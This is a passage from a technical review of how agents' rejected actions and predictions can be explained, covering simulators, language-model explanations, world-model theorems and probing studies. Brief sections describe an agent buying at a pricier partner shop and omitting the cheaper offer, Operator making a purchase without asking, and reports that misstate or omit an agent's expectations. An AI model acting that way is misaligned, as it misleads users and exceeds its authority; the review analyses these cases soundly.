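An agent trained in this way can show what it would do if it believed something else. Someone could tell the delivery robot that the short corridor is dry today and watch whether it changes its route. This tests how the robot responds to a counterfactual state, but its reports don't predict how either route would end. Roy and colleagues suggest that the reports could also include goals and plans, given suitable training data. In their experiments, they had to wipe the agent's memory before each edited report, so the report had to contain everything the agent needed to know. They accept that this is unrealistic for more complex tasks.

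## Letting a language model describe the alternatives

Most of the methods so far phrase their answers with fixed templates and rely on concepts that a designer chose in advance. Van der Waa and colleagues needed classifiers that could recognise a forest, and Madumal and colleagues needed a graph of nine named variables. But people ask questions like "Why is it being so cautious?" or "Couldn't it have waited?", which don't use those concepts and often leave the foil unsaid. A language model can interpret such a question, work out the likely foil from the context, and phrase the answer for the person who asked. Researchers who favour this approach think it can replace the templates and most of the hand-made concepts.

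A language model can fluently describe an action the agent didn't take without having any information about what that action would have led to. Suppose someone asks why the delivery robot didn't take the short corridor, and a language model replies that the short corridor is quicker but its floor can be slippery. The model could have generated this reply after running a hundred simulated trips and counting 25 falls, or just because corridors in general have slippery floors, and a reader couldn't tell which from the wording.

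An answer is grounded in a simulator if a program ran the alternative and the answer reports the result. Anyone with the simulator can check the answer by repeating the run. A composed answer draws only on the text in the model's context and what the model learned in training. It may well be right, but there is no run to check it against.

*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not use a simulator. The method condenses an agent's observed states and actions into a description of its behaviour and passes this to a language model, which explains the behaviour and answers follow-up questions, including counterfactual ones. In the paper's user studies, the explanations were as helpful as a human expert's. But a record of behaviour contains no outcomes for actions the agent never took, so the language model has to infer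 them from general knowledge.

### Questioning a simulator about another agent

AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) lets a language model run experiments in a simulator. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues first described it in 2025 and revised it in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2026). Like CEMA, it is based on the psychological theory that people identify causes by imagining similar worlds. In AXIS the language model chooses which of these worlds to simulate, whereas CEMA samples them at random.

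The model can send the simulator four kinds of query:

- **add** puts a new vehicle on the road, with a starting point and a destination
- **remove** takes a vehicle out from the start
- **whatif** makes a vehicle carry out a named manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, from a given time
- **what** looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time

AXIS first converts the recorded scene into text and gives it to the model with the user's question. The model picks a query, the simulator runs it, and AXIS converts the result into text, including the rewards of the vehicle in question. The model then writes a provisional explanation and picks another query. After ten rounds, or earlier if it signals that it has enough information, the model writes a final answer from the whole history.

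One scenario is much like the lane change in CEMA's example, with vehicle 1 cutting in front of vehicle 0, the self-driving car. A user asks, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" Gyevnár and colleagues illustrate the process with four queries:

| Query | Result from the simulator | What the model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
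| remove(1) | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| what(2, 60) | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence on the decision |

The final answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change blocked its path and slowed it down.

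The "whatif" query produces a counterfactual outcome, and the "remove" query produces a counterfactual state. An answer that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for this scenario includes both, explaining that the car had to slow down a lot when it stayed in its lane and didn't need to change lanes when the other vehicle didn't merge.

Forcing a change and watching the result also avoids CEMA's reliance on correlation. For example, removing a vehicle that braked only in response to the lane change would not stop the car from changing lanes.

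The conclusion about vehicle 2 is less well supported than the others. The model only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing and inferred that it didn't matter, without running the "remove" query that would have tested this. So even an answer that draws on a simulator can contain steps that the model wrote without simulating them, and a reader of the explanation can't tell which ones they are.

Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 had the same description of the scene and the information that vehicle 1 had moved to the right. Its answer was that vehicle 1 had "moved ahead, creating space" for the car to overtake. This is plausible but reverses vehicle 1's effect, because vehicle 1 was in the way.

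Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5. It rated how well each explanation matched an expert's on a scale from 1 to 5, then used the explanation to predict the car's goal and its next action. In each cell of the table, the score on the left is for the same model without the simulator:

| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
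|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge got the goal right 56% of the time and the next action 53%. The explanations that Llama composed without the simulator therefore made the judge worse at predicting the next action, which is the clearest sign in the data that a composed explanation can mislead.

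Many of the differences in the rest of the table could be chance, because most of the percentages have a standard error of about 10 points. The comparison also favours AXIS, because each AXIS score comes from the round whose explanation the judge rated best, while the plain model had only one attempt. When the judge's ratings are noisy, the best of several attempts will usually score higher than a single attempt, even if the simulator doesn't help. Correctness rose for all five models, but some of that rise probably comes from this selection.

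The models also failed to make some of the queries they needed. In two scenarios another driver behaved irrationally. The models mostly ignored this, apparently because they treated all drivers as following the rules and never tried forcing a vehicle to break them. In three scenarios a building or another obstacle hid a vehicle from the car. The prompt mentioned that hidden vehicles might be present, and an "add" query could have put one there, but the models either missed the hidden vehicle or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and based its whole explanation on that one result.

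AXIS also relies on hand-made concepts. Somebody has to define the manoeuvres and write a simulator that can start from a given state and override what a vehicle would otherwise do. If the simulator mispredicts how other drivers react, the explanation will be wrong too.

### Turning a question into a foil policy

*TalkToAgent* uses language models to operate existing explanation tools, on the grounds that most users don't know which tool would answer their question. The agent in its test case controls four connected water tanks by setting the voltages of two pumps. It tries to keep the two lower tanks at target levels, but each pump feeds more than one tank, so correcting one level can upset the other.

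Five copies of a language model divide the work. A coordinator reads the question and picks a tool. If the question needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that the resulting behaviour matches the user's request, and a debugger suggests fixes. An explainer then describes the charts this produces in words.

Someone might ask what would happen if the agent were more conservative. The coordinator translates the adjective into a number, α, which changes how quickly the pump voltages move:

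new voltage = last new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − last new voltage)

If the agent would raise a pump from 2 volts to 8 and hold it there, an α of 0.3 moves the voltage 30% of the remaining distance at each step, first to 3.8 volts and then to 5.06. An α above 1 makes the voltage overshoot, which represents "aggressive" control. Users don't have to know about α, but they may not realise that "conservative" here means "slower to change". An operator who meant "keep the tanks further from overflowing" would get an accurate simulation of a behaviour they hadn't asked about.

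The coder writes a program when the user asks about a completely different policy. In one example, a user asks what would happen if a simple on-off controller ran the pumps for 200 seconds, setting each to 8 volts when the error in its tank's level was below zero and to 1 volt otherwise. The system writes this controller, runs it in the simulator from the same moment, and then hands control back to the original agent. It reports that the first tank dropped sharply below its target, the second overshot, and the reward was lower throughout.

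The main test measured how often the coordinator chose the right type of tool for a question. On 90 sample questions, GPT-4.1 did so 97.5% of the time when its prompt included a few examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model tested scored 85% without examples. In a second test, the system had to write ten foil policies, seven times each, with up to ten attempts. Without the debugger, the coder often got stuck repeating the same error. The evaluator also caught programs that ran without errors but did the wrong thing, such as one that failed to keep a pump at full power whenever a tank was low. These results show that the system usually simulates what the user asked for, but the tests didn't measure whether its explanations are accurate or useful, and the paper includes no user study.

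The language model's text can also misdescribe a correct simulation. In one example, the user asks about doing the opposite of what the agent did, to stop the first tank's level from briefly moving the wrong way. According to the paper's discussion, the opposite control relieved this problem immediately but made it worse in the second tank. The printed answer, however, is that it worsened both immediate and long-term control, which contradicts the discussion on the effect the user asked about. The simulated charts are fully reproducible, but the wording can change between runs, so users should see the chart as well as the text.

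*TalkToAgent* can also have the coder split the agent's reward function into named parts and show how each part would develop in simulation. This resembles reward decomposition but doesn't require retraining the agent. However, the figures come from the simulator, so they would not reveal the agent's mistaken expectations, unlike Juozapaitis and colleagues' separate Q-values.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a later system that changes the user's request instead of the agent's action. It is designed for language-model agents that control other equipment, and it shows what would have happened if the user had asked for something else. The system edits the original request and reruns the agent with the same random numbers used for its first response. The randomness in the environment is harder to recover because nobody recorded it, so a trained neural network estimates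 it from what happened. The system then simulates the new actions under that estimate, and a language model writes the report the user would have received. This method follows Pearl's three steps, so its answer applies to that particular occasion rather than an average one.

### Agents that write down what they expect

A language-model agent can also predict the results of its options before choosing one. These predictions are meant to improve its choice, but because they are in ordinary language, a designer could save the ones about rejected options and show them to people.

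*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early example for agents that use websites. Some programs explore a site by trying an action and going back if it fails, but an agent can't always undo an order or a change to an account, so WebDreamer explores in text. A language model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it describes how the page would change, then scores that imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages several such scores for each action and takes the highest-scoring action.

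In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. The model describes what each action would lead to, "Electronics" gets the highest score at 0.8, and the agent clicks it. If a user later asked why the agent didn't use the text box, the system could show the model's prediction for that option. Unlike an AXIS explanation, this prediction was written before the agent chose, so it could reveal a mistaken expectation, such as the delivery robot's wrong odds of a fall.

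Gu and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent completed:

| Test | Without predictions | WebDreamer | Real exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of websites) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not practical |
| Mind2Web-Live (live websites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not practical |

These figures come from GPT-4o, and agents have improved much since. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model scored the candidate actions directly, without predictions, which suggests that the predictions helped the agent choose. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one. The model tended to imagine helpful next actions that its own predicted page didn't offer, so every option looked promising. A person reading such predictions would also struggle to see why one option was better than another.

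By 2026 many systems used this idea. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes systems that simulate several futures to choose among them from systems that check an action the agent has already proposed, and block or rewrite it if the predicted result is bad. *R-WoM* (2025) applies look-ahead to agents that operate a whole computer, where many actions are hard or impossible to undo.

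*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts the next screen in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. One model describes in words what a click would change, and a second model edits the current screenshot to match. When the task is to add a password to an Excel workbook, the system produces a picture of the screen that would follow each candidate click, and the agent picks "Protect Workbook". An ordinary user could easily understand such a picture.

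Guan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the forecasts separately from their effect on the agent's choices. GPT-5 scored the written predictions against descriptions of what had actually changed, and the average was 0.69 out of 1, up from 0.60 before training. In another test, an agent chose its next action once from the real screen and once from the predicted description. The choices matched 56% of the time for one agent and 47% for another, although some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between runs. The predicted pictures slightly raised task scores for all four agents tested, from 0.456 to 0.472 for GPT-4o and from 0.390 to 0.419 for the agent that gained most. Adding the written prediction to the picture usually made results worse. Guan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the words and pictures contradicted each other, leaving the agent with no good way to decide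 between them, or because the errors in the two predictions added up.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested whether better forecasts would solve the problem. Their agent proposed three actions at each step, and a judge, which was the same language model with a different prompt, picked one. In some runs the judge saw predictions in text. In others it saw the real future. The researchers saved the state of the computer, carried out each action, took a screenshot, and restored the saved state. They also varied whether the agent had a tutorial for the task. With one mid-sized model and a limit of 50 steps, the agent completed the following shares of 360 tasks, with ranges covering different methods and numbers of steps ahead:

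| | No preview | Predictions in text | Real future screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tutorial | 47.4% | 47.0–49.4% | 46.8–50.6% |
| With a tutorial | 57.4% | 51.5–54.0% | 57.5–58.0% |

Even perfect forecasts added little, and almost nothing once the agent had a tutorial. A newer model with a tutorial completed 71.0% of tasks without previews and between 70.1% and 72.3% with real screenshots. Nguyen and colleagues used another language model to sort 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had seen the real future. Most often, the agent wrongly treated the task as finished. The next most common problem was that the judge failed to identify which future made progress, and it often repeated an action that had already failed. All the models came from the Qwen family, and the researchers had not trained the judges to use previews, so other models may do better.

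If an agent writes predictions and then chooses much as it would have without them, presenting those predictions as the reason for its choice would mislead people. Gu and colleagues' ablation suggests that WebDreamer's predictions did affect its choices in 2024. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests without tutorials, WebDreamer's predictions lowered the success rate or left it about the same. A designer who wants to use an agent's saved predictions as explanations would have to check that changing a prediction changes that agent's choice.

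Saved predictions also cover only the options the agent considered. If the user asks about an action that was never a candidate, or that the model discarded before the prediction stage, there is no saved prediction to show. The system could write one when the user asks, but it would not be a record of what the agent expected.

### Explaining before the action

If the agent has predictions before it acts, people could see them while they can still stop it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue for this from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent who is unsure how far their authority extends can check with the person they work for. Desai and Riedl propose that, before any irreversible action, AI agents explain what they have understood and what they intend to do.

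In one example, a user tells an agent to get a document to an office by 9 a.m. the next day and adds that it is urgent. The agent picks the most expensive courier, and the user learns from the receipt that it cost 150 dollars. If the agent explained afterwards that the user had stressed urgency and set no price limit, this would help settle whether it stayed within its authority, but the money may be gone. An explanation beforehand would let the user add a limit. The receipt also shows that the courier promised delivery before 10 a.m., so the document could arrive up to an hour late. A preview of the outcome would have given the user a chance to notice this too.

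The main difficulty is deciding when the agent should interrupt the user. Desai and Riedl cite a journalist's report that OpenAI's Operator, an agent meant to ask before any significant or irreversible step, bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. An agent that asked about every step would avoid such surprises, but it would frustrate users and defeat the purpose of delegating the task.

Desai and Riedl want the agent to explain its chosen action but don't ask it to describe the outcomes of the options it rejected. Another of their examples shows why such descriptions could be useful. A user asks for a record player for under 450 dollars, and the agent buys one for 350 dollars although another shop has the same model for 300. The agent may have chosen the more expensive shop because its maker earns a commission there. The purchase is within budget, so a receipt or a preview of the purchase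 alone wouldn't make the user suspicious, but a preview that included the 300-dollar offer would.

That works only if the agent reports the cheaper offer, and an agent that favours its maker's partners may leave it out. Desai and Riedl's main remedy is to train agents to be loyal to their users. They also caution that a language model's stated reasons, including its step-by-step reasoning, may not match how it reached its decision. They therefore doubt that such an explanation should settle legal liability by itself.

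## Whether the agent has a prediction to report

A user who asks why the delivery robot avoided the short corridor assumes that the robot expected something to happen there. If it had no such expectation, any "prediction" in the answer was made up after the choice, even if it turns out to be accurate. Designers can avoid this problem by building a record of predictions into the agent, as with belief maps. Most agents lack such a record, and theorists have proved results about them that seem to conflict.

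### One value, many futures

Yau and colleagues proved that when an environment has more than one best policy, nobody can reliably work out from an agent's Q-values which future it expected. Their proof uses an example in which an agent can go up or down from the start, and either way reaches a junction with one exit worth 2 and another worth 1. A trained agent takes the better exit at either junction, so going up and going down are each worth 2. Any method that tried to infer the route from that value would give the same answer for an agent that goes up and an agent that goes down, so it would be wrong about one of them. The proof also rules out training a separate model to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of other agents with similar Q-values.

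The same thing happens to the delivery robot if better drainage lowers the chance of a fall in the short corridor from 25% to 20%. The short corridor is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−14) = 2, the same as the long one. The robot therefore stores the same number for a slow but certain delivery as for a route that ends in a fall one time in five.

A tie between two routes makes the ambiguity easy to see, but it isn't necessary. If a route has n steps and a chance p of a fall, its value is

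10 − 20p − n

A value of 1 could mean 4 steps with a 25% chance of a fall, 7 steps with a 10% chance, or 9 steps with no risk. The mistaken robot's −4 could mean 4 steps with a 50% chance of a fall, or 9 steps with a 25% chance. An engineer who saw the −4 couldn't tell whether the robot had overestimated the risk or the length of the corridor. The engineer could use the equation to calculate the risk by assuming that the robot has the length right, but couldn't check that assumption from the value alone.

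The theorem is about values, but some agents also contain other information. A robot that stores only a table of Q-values can predict nothing about the short corridor except an expected score. A neural network's internal activity may hold information that doesn't appear in the values it outputs. An agent that can pursue many goals may also reveal much more through its choices than one set of values could.

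### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that still perform well after their environment changes. The agent knows what has changed, for example that a variable now has a fixed value, but it cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent's expected score stays close to the best possible after every such change, then in almost all decision tasks its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The closer the agent is to the best score, the more accurate the model.

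To reconstruct the model, they mix different changes in varying proportions and look for the point where the agent's choice switches. For example, an experimenter could tell the delivery robot the probability that the short corridor's floor will be wet, and raise it step by step. The robot switches to the long corridor at 20% if a wet floor always causes a fall, and at 40% if it causes one only half the time. Someone who knows the scores can therefore use the switching point to work out how often a wet floor causes a fall.

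Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem doesn't strictly cover this robot, because the robot's choice of corridor affects whether it falls. To keep the proofs simple, they assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, as when a program labels an image. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

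A related theorem deals directly with what each action leads to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and where the transition probabilities never change. The agent can accept many goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

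√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.25, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the truth. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes about a hundred times as many sub-goals. The result covers every action in every state, including actions the agent would normally reject.

The procedure extracts these probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose someone stands the delivery robot up after every fall, so that it can always make another trip. The robot must enter the short corridor 100 times. Before it starts, it must turn left to bet that it will fall at most r times, or right to bet that it will fall more than r times. When r is 0, a competent robot turns right. The experimenter repeats the offer with r at 1, 2, 3 and so on until the robot changes its bet. A robot that is perfect at these goals switches when r reaches 25, the median number of falls, so the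 experimenter can conclude that the chance of a fall is close to 25% without the robot ever having to state a probability. A less competent robot may switch somewhat early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

A robot that wrongly puts the chance of a fall at 50% would switch at 50 and choose the worse bet for every r from 25 to 49, so it would not be competent enough for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure can recover an agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. An engineer looking for false beliefs would want this version. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that there is one.

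The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With the same n and δ, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 could be almost five times the probability itself. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that an action occasionally leads to disaster. The theorem gives no guarantee for agents that only pursue goals about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

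They tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from records of random actions, and even the best-trained ones failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

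Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average, not on every goal.

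These theorems concern what usually follows an action. Nayebi also proved that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened on a particular trip, which was the difficulty with the two-speed robot's fall.

### Why both results can be true

Yau and colleagues start from the values an agent has learned for one goal, while Richens and colleagues start from an agent's choices across a large family of goals, where each new goal adds information. When the chance of a fall is 20%, the robot values the short corridor at 2, but that value alone doesn't determine both the risk and the length. Suppose the robot has also learned a second task, where a fall still loses the delivery but carries no penalty. The corridor is then worth 10 − 10p − n, and the robot values it at 4. The only combination that fits both values is 4 steps and a 20% chance of a fall.

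In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an observer can learn about an environment from an agent with only one goal. If the environment has n states and m actions, an observer who initially knows nothing about it gains n log₂ m bits of information from seeing the policy that earns the most reward. That is just enough to write down one action for each state. For a grid of 16 squares with 4 moves, the policy provides 32 bits, while a full transition model contains 960 independent probabilities. The proof assumes an agent that sees the whole state, has no memory and never acts at random.

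A narrow agent can therefore act perfectly while its policy reveals very little about the actions it rejects, but an agent that is good at many goals must have learned much more. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If none of the robot's goals depended on whether walls got scraped, it could be excellent at all of them and have no prediction about scraping. The wide range of goals that language-model agents handle is a reason to expect that they have learned a good deal about what their actions lead to, but it isn't proof, because the web is neither finite nor unchanging.

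Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their procedure extracts the information by giving the agent new goals. A robot may be able to bet correctly on falls when asked, but may never have estimated the chance of a fall while choosing a corridor.

### Looking inside trained networks

To find out what an agent predicted while it was choosing, researchers have to examine its internal activity from that time. A prediction found there can support an explanation of a rejected action only if it is about that action. If the explanation gives the prediction as the reason for the choice, the prediction must also have influenced the choice.

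In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for predictions in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no explicit transition model, but its network performs three rounds of internal computation before every move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

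They used linear probes, simple classifiers that identify a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Both did far better than probes that were given only the board. Their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, which suggests that the agent was using the extra time to improve its plan.

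The researchers then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They changed its internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as part of its plan. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels where the edit concerned the agent's own route and 200 where it concerned the route of a box:

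| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied widely between edits, but the gap was large in most cases. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the agent saved during training. The versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from extra thinking time.

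This is strong evidence that the agent makes predictions and that they influence what it does. However, the probes were trained to detect what the agent was going to do, so most of the evidence is about the actions it chose. The evidence about rejected actions consists of individual examples. In one, the agent's activity first contains a direct route for a box, then a longer route once the direct one turns out to be blocked. By the time the agent moves, it may have no trace of the abandoned route to report. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

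Researchers have found that a chess network still contained a prediction about a rejected move when it chose a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the search program that normally assists it. Earlier research had shown that when this network solves a puzzle, its activity represents later moves in the solution. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move after an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and, using the same selection criteria, 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

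The network had looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles too. Probes could read the later moves of the winning line from its activity, and disrupting the activity that represented these moves lowered the probability the network gave the winning move. The researchers also had the network evaluate the position after the winning move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the winning move.

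Most of the forgotten solutions sacrificed a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. The late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

It would be false to explain one of these choices by saying that the network expected the sacrifice to fail. An accurate report of what the network found by looking ahead would not explain the choice either, because a learned preference for safety overrode what it found. The evidence is also limited to puzzles with a single clearly winning line, so it doesn't show that the network looks ahead in the same way for the many other legal moves.

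Researchers have found traces of unused options in language models as well. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a path-finding task with two correct paths and a decoy. When a model found one correct path, its internal activity also contained information about the other. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead solved the task more reliably than one trained to predict only the next token, and it retained more information about the other path.

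*Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible explanations for such a finding. The model may have stored only how the places on the map connect, it may have worked out where each path would lead, or the decoder that researchers use to read its activity may have reconstructed the unused path. More than one of these can be true. The model made a prediction about the option it rejected only if it worked out where the unused path leads. The paper draws a similar distinction for a language model that plays Othello. The model represents the current board, but this doesn't mean it represents the boards that would follow from moves it doesn't make.

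### A test for a particular agent

If an agent plans with an explicit transition model, designers can log its rollouts and check whether any begins with the rejected action. For a model-free agent, they need to run an experiment, which could work as follows for the delivery robot.

The robot trains at many junctions, each with a differently coloured sign. The short corridors differ in length and in how often they are wet, and the robot can learn these facts only by exploring during training. The long corridor is always worth 2 and every short corridor is worth less, so the trained robot always goes the long way. An observer can't tell from its behaviour how the short corridors differ. Some have the same value but different risks. For example, a corridor of 4 steps with a 25% chance of a fall and one of 7 steps with a 10% chance are both worth 1.

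Researchers then train a probe to estimate the chance of a fall in the short corridor from the robot's internal activity just before it moves, and test the probe at junctions that weren't used to train it. If the probe can distinguish corridors that have the same value, the robot has learned more about them than their value. A second probe given only the signs should fail, because the colours are uninformative to anyone who hasn't explored the corridors. At a few junctions, the researchers also make the floor wet twice as often during the robot's training as it will be afterwards. If the first probe estimates the inflated risk at these junctions, it is picking up the robot's own mistaken expectation.

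The researchers test whether the expectation affects the choice by editing it. If they lower the expected risk in the 4-step corridor from 25% to 10%, that corridor should be worth 4 to the robot, and the robot should take it. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect. If the robot still takes the long corridor after the targeted edit, its expectation may be like the chess network's forgotten solutions, which are present but don't determine the choice. Bush and colleagues' interventions come close to this test, but they changed the agent's planned route rather than its expectation about the route it rejected.

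A failed probe would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the robot might store the risk in a form that a simple classifier can't read. If better probes also found nothing, designers could still offer a simulator's answer, but not as the robot's own prediction.

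## Whether the reported prediction is accurate and honest

Even if the delivery robot has an expectation about the short corridor, its report can fail in three ways. The robot may expect to fall on half its trips and say so, when the true rate is one in four. It may expect to fall on half its trips but report one in four, which is the true rate but not what it expects. Or it may report only that the short corridor would have saved four steps, which is true but leaves out the risk of falling.

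An engineer can detect the wrong prediction by studying the corridor, but must look inside the robot to detect the mismatch. The omission is harder to detect because the report would pass both checks.

### Errors that build up along a rollout

When a transition model takes its own predictions as input, every later step starts from a slightly wrong place. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the model's dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. Then

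error after h steps ≤ L × (error after h − 1 steps) + ε

When L is above 1, this limit grows roughly like εLʰ/(L − 1), a result that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to explain why long rollouts go wrong. If a model misplaces a robot by up to 1 cm per step, the limits are:

| | L | After 5 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shrink | 0.9 | 4.1 cm | 9.3 cm |
| Errors persist | 1 | 5 cm | 25 cm |
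| Errors grow | 1.1 | 6.1 cm | 98 cm |

Models with the same one-step accuracy can give a usable forecast in one environment and a worthless one in another. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, showed this in an early set of experiments with artificial systems whose stability they could adjust. The error soon levelled off in stable systems, rose quickly as systems approached instability, and grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. The system affected the error more than the model's design did.

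Newer models have the same problem. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Push-T, a simulated task where an agent pushes a block into position. Each prediction covered 5 time steps, so predicting 25 steps ahead took five predictions in a row. For the five models that work from images, the squared error was 8 to 23 times as large after 25 steps as after 5. If five equal errors simply added up, it would be 25 times as large. For three models that received the true positions instead of images, it was 38 to 59 times as large, though their error after 5 steps was much lower.

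*Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) reports that error grew more slowly in predictions about intensive-care patients. Over eight steps, the best model's error rose from 8.52 to 10.28. Two strong forecasting programs lost about a third of their advantage over assuming that nothing would change. The test used the doses doctors actually gave, so it doesn't measure how well the models predict the effect of a different dose.

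Designers can slow the growth of prediction error. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model that predicted the end state directly was more accurate on robot data than a chain of short predictions when looking 1.5 seconds or more ahead. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) recommends combining 100 models instead of the usual handful and rescaling their internal signals. But according to the review *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), no known remedy eliminates the problem. Good short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of long-term accuracy. *SmallWorlds* (2025) describes a model whose error was fairly low at first but then grew exponentially.

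An explanation that contrasts two courses of action needs only the difference between their predicted outcomes, so errors common to both predictions would cancel out. But the model has usually been trained on far more data about one course than the other, so its errors may differ between the two and not cancel.

### Actions the agent rarely tried

Imagine that the delivery robot also goes down ramps. Each degree of slope adds 2 units of speed and each notch of braking removes 1, and the robot always brakes by one notch per degree. Every recorded trip therefore shows a gain of 1 unit per degree. A model that had learned that each degree adds 1 unit and braking has no effect would fit these records perfectly. But if the robot had not braked on a 5-degree ramp, it would have gained 10 units, while the model would predict a gain of 5.

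Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, worked out how bad this can get in systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Let σ be the random part of the agent's actions, on a scale where 0 means that the state fully determines the action and 1 means that the action is entirely random. They proved that a model whose excess squared error is δ on the agent's usual actions can have an error of

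δ / σ²

on actions that vary freely. If σ is 0.1, the error on alternatives can be 100 times as large. This is something the training data would allow, and an actual model may do better. In their simulations, though, models trained with σ at 0 did predict the usual actions accurately and the alternatives badly. Adding variety to the actions reduced the error, and agents that planned with the models then chose better.

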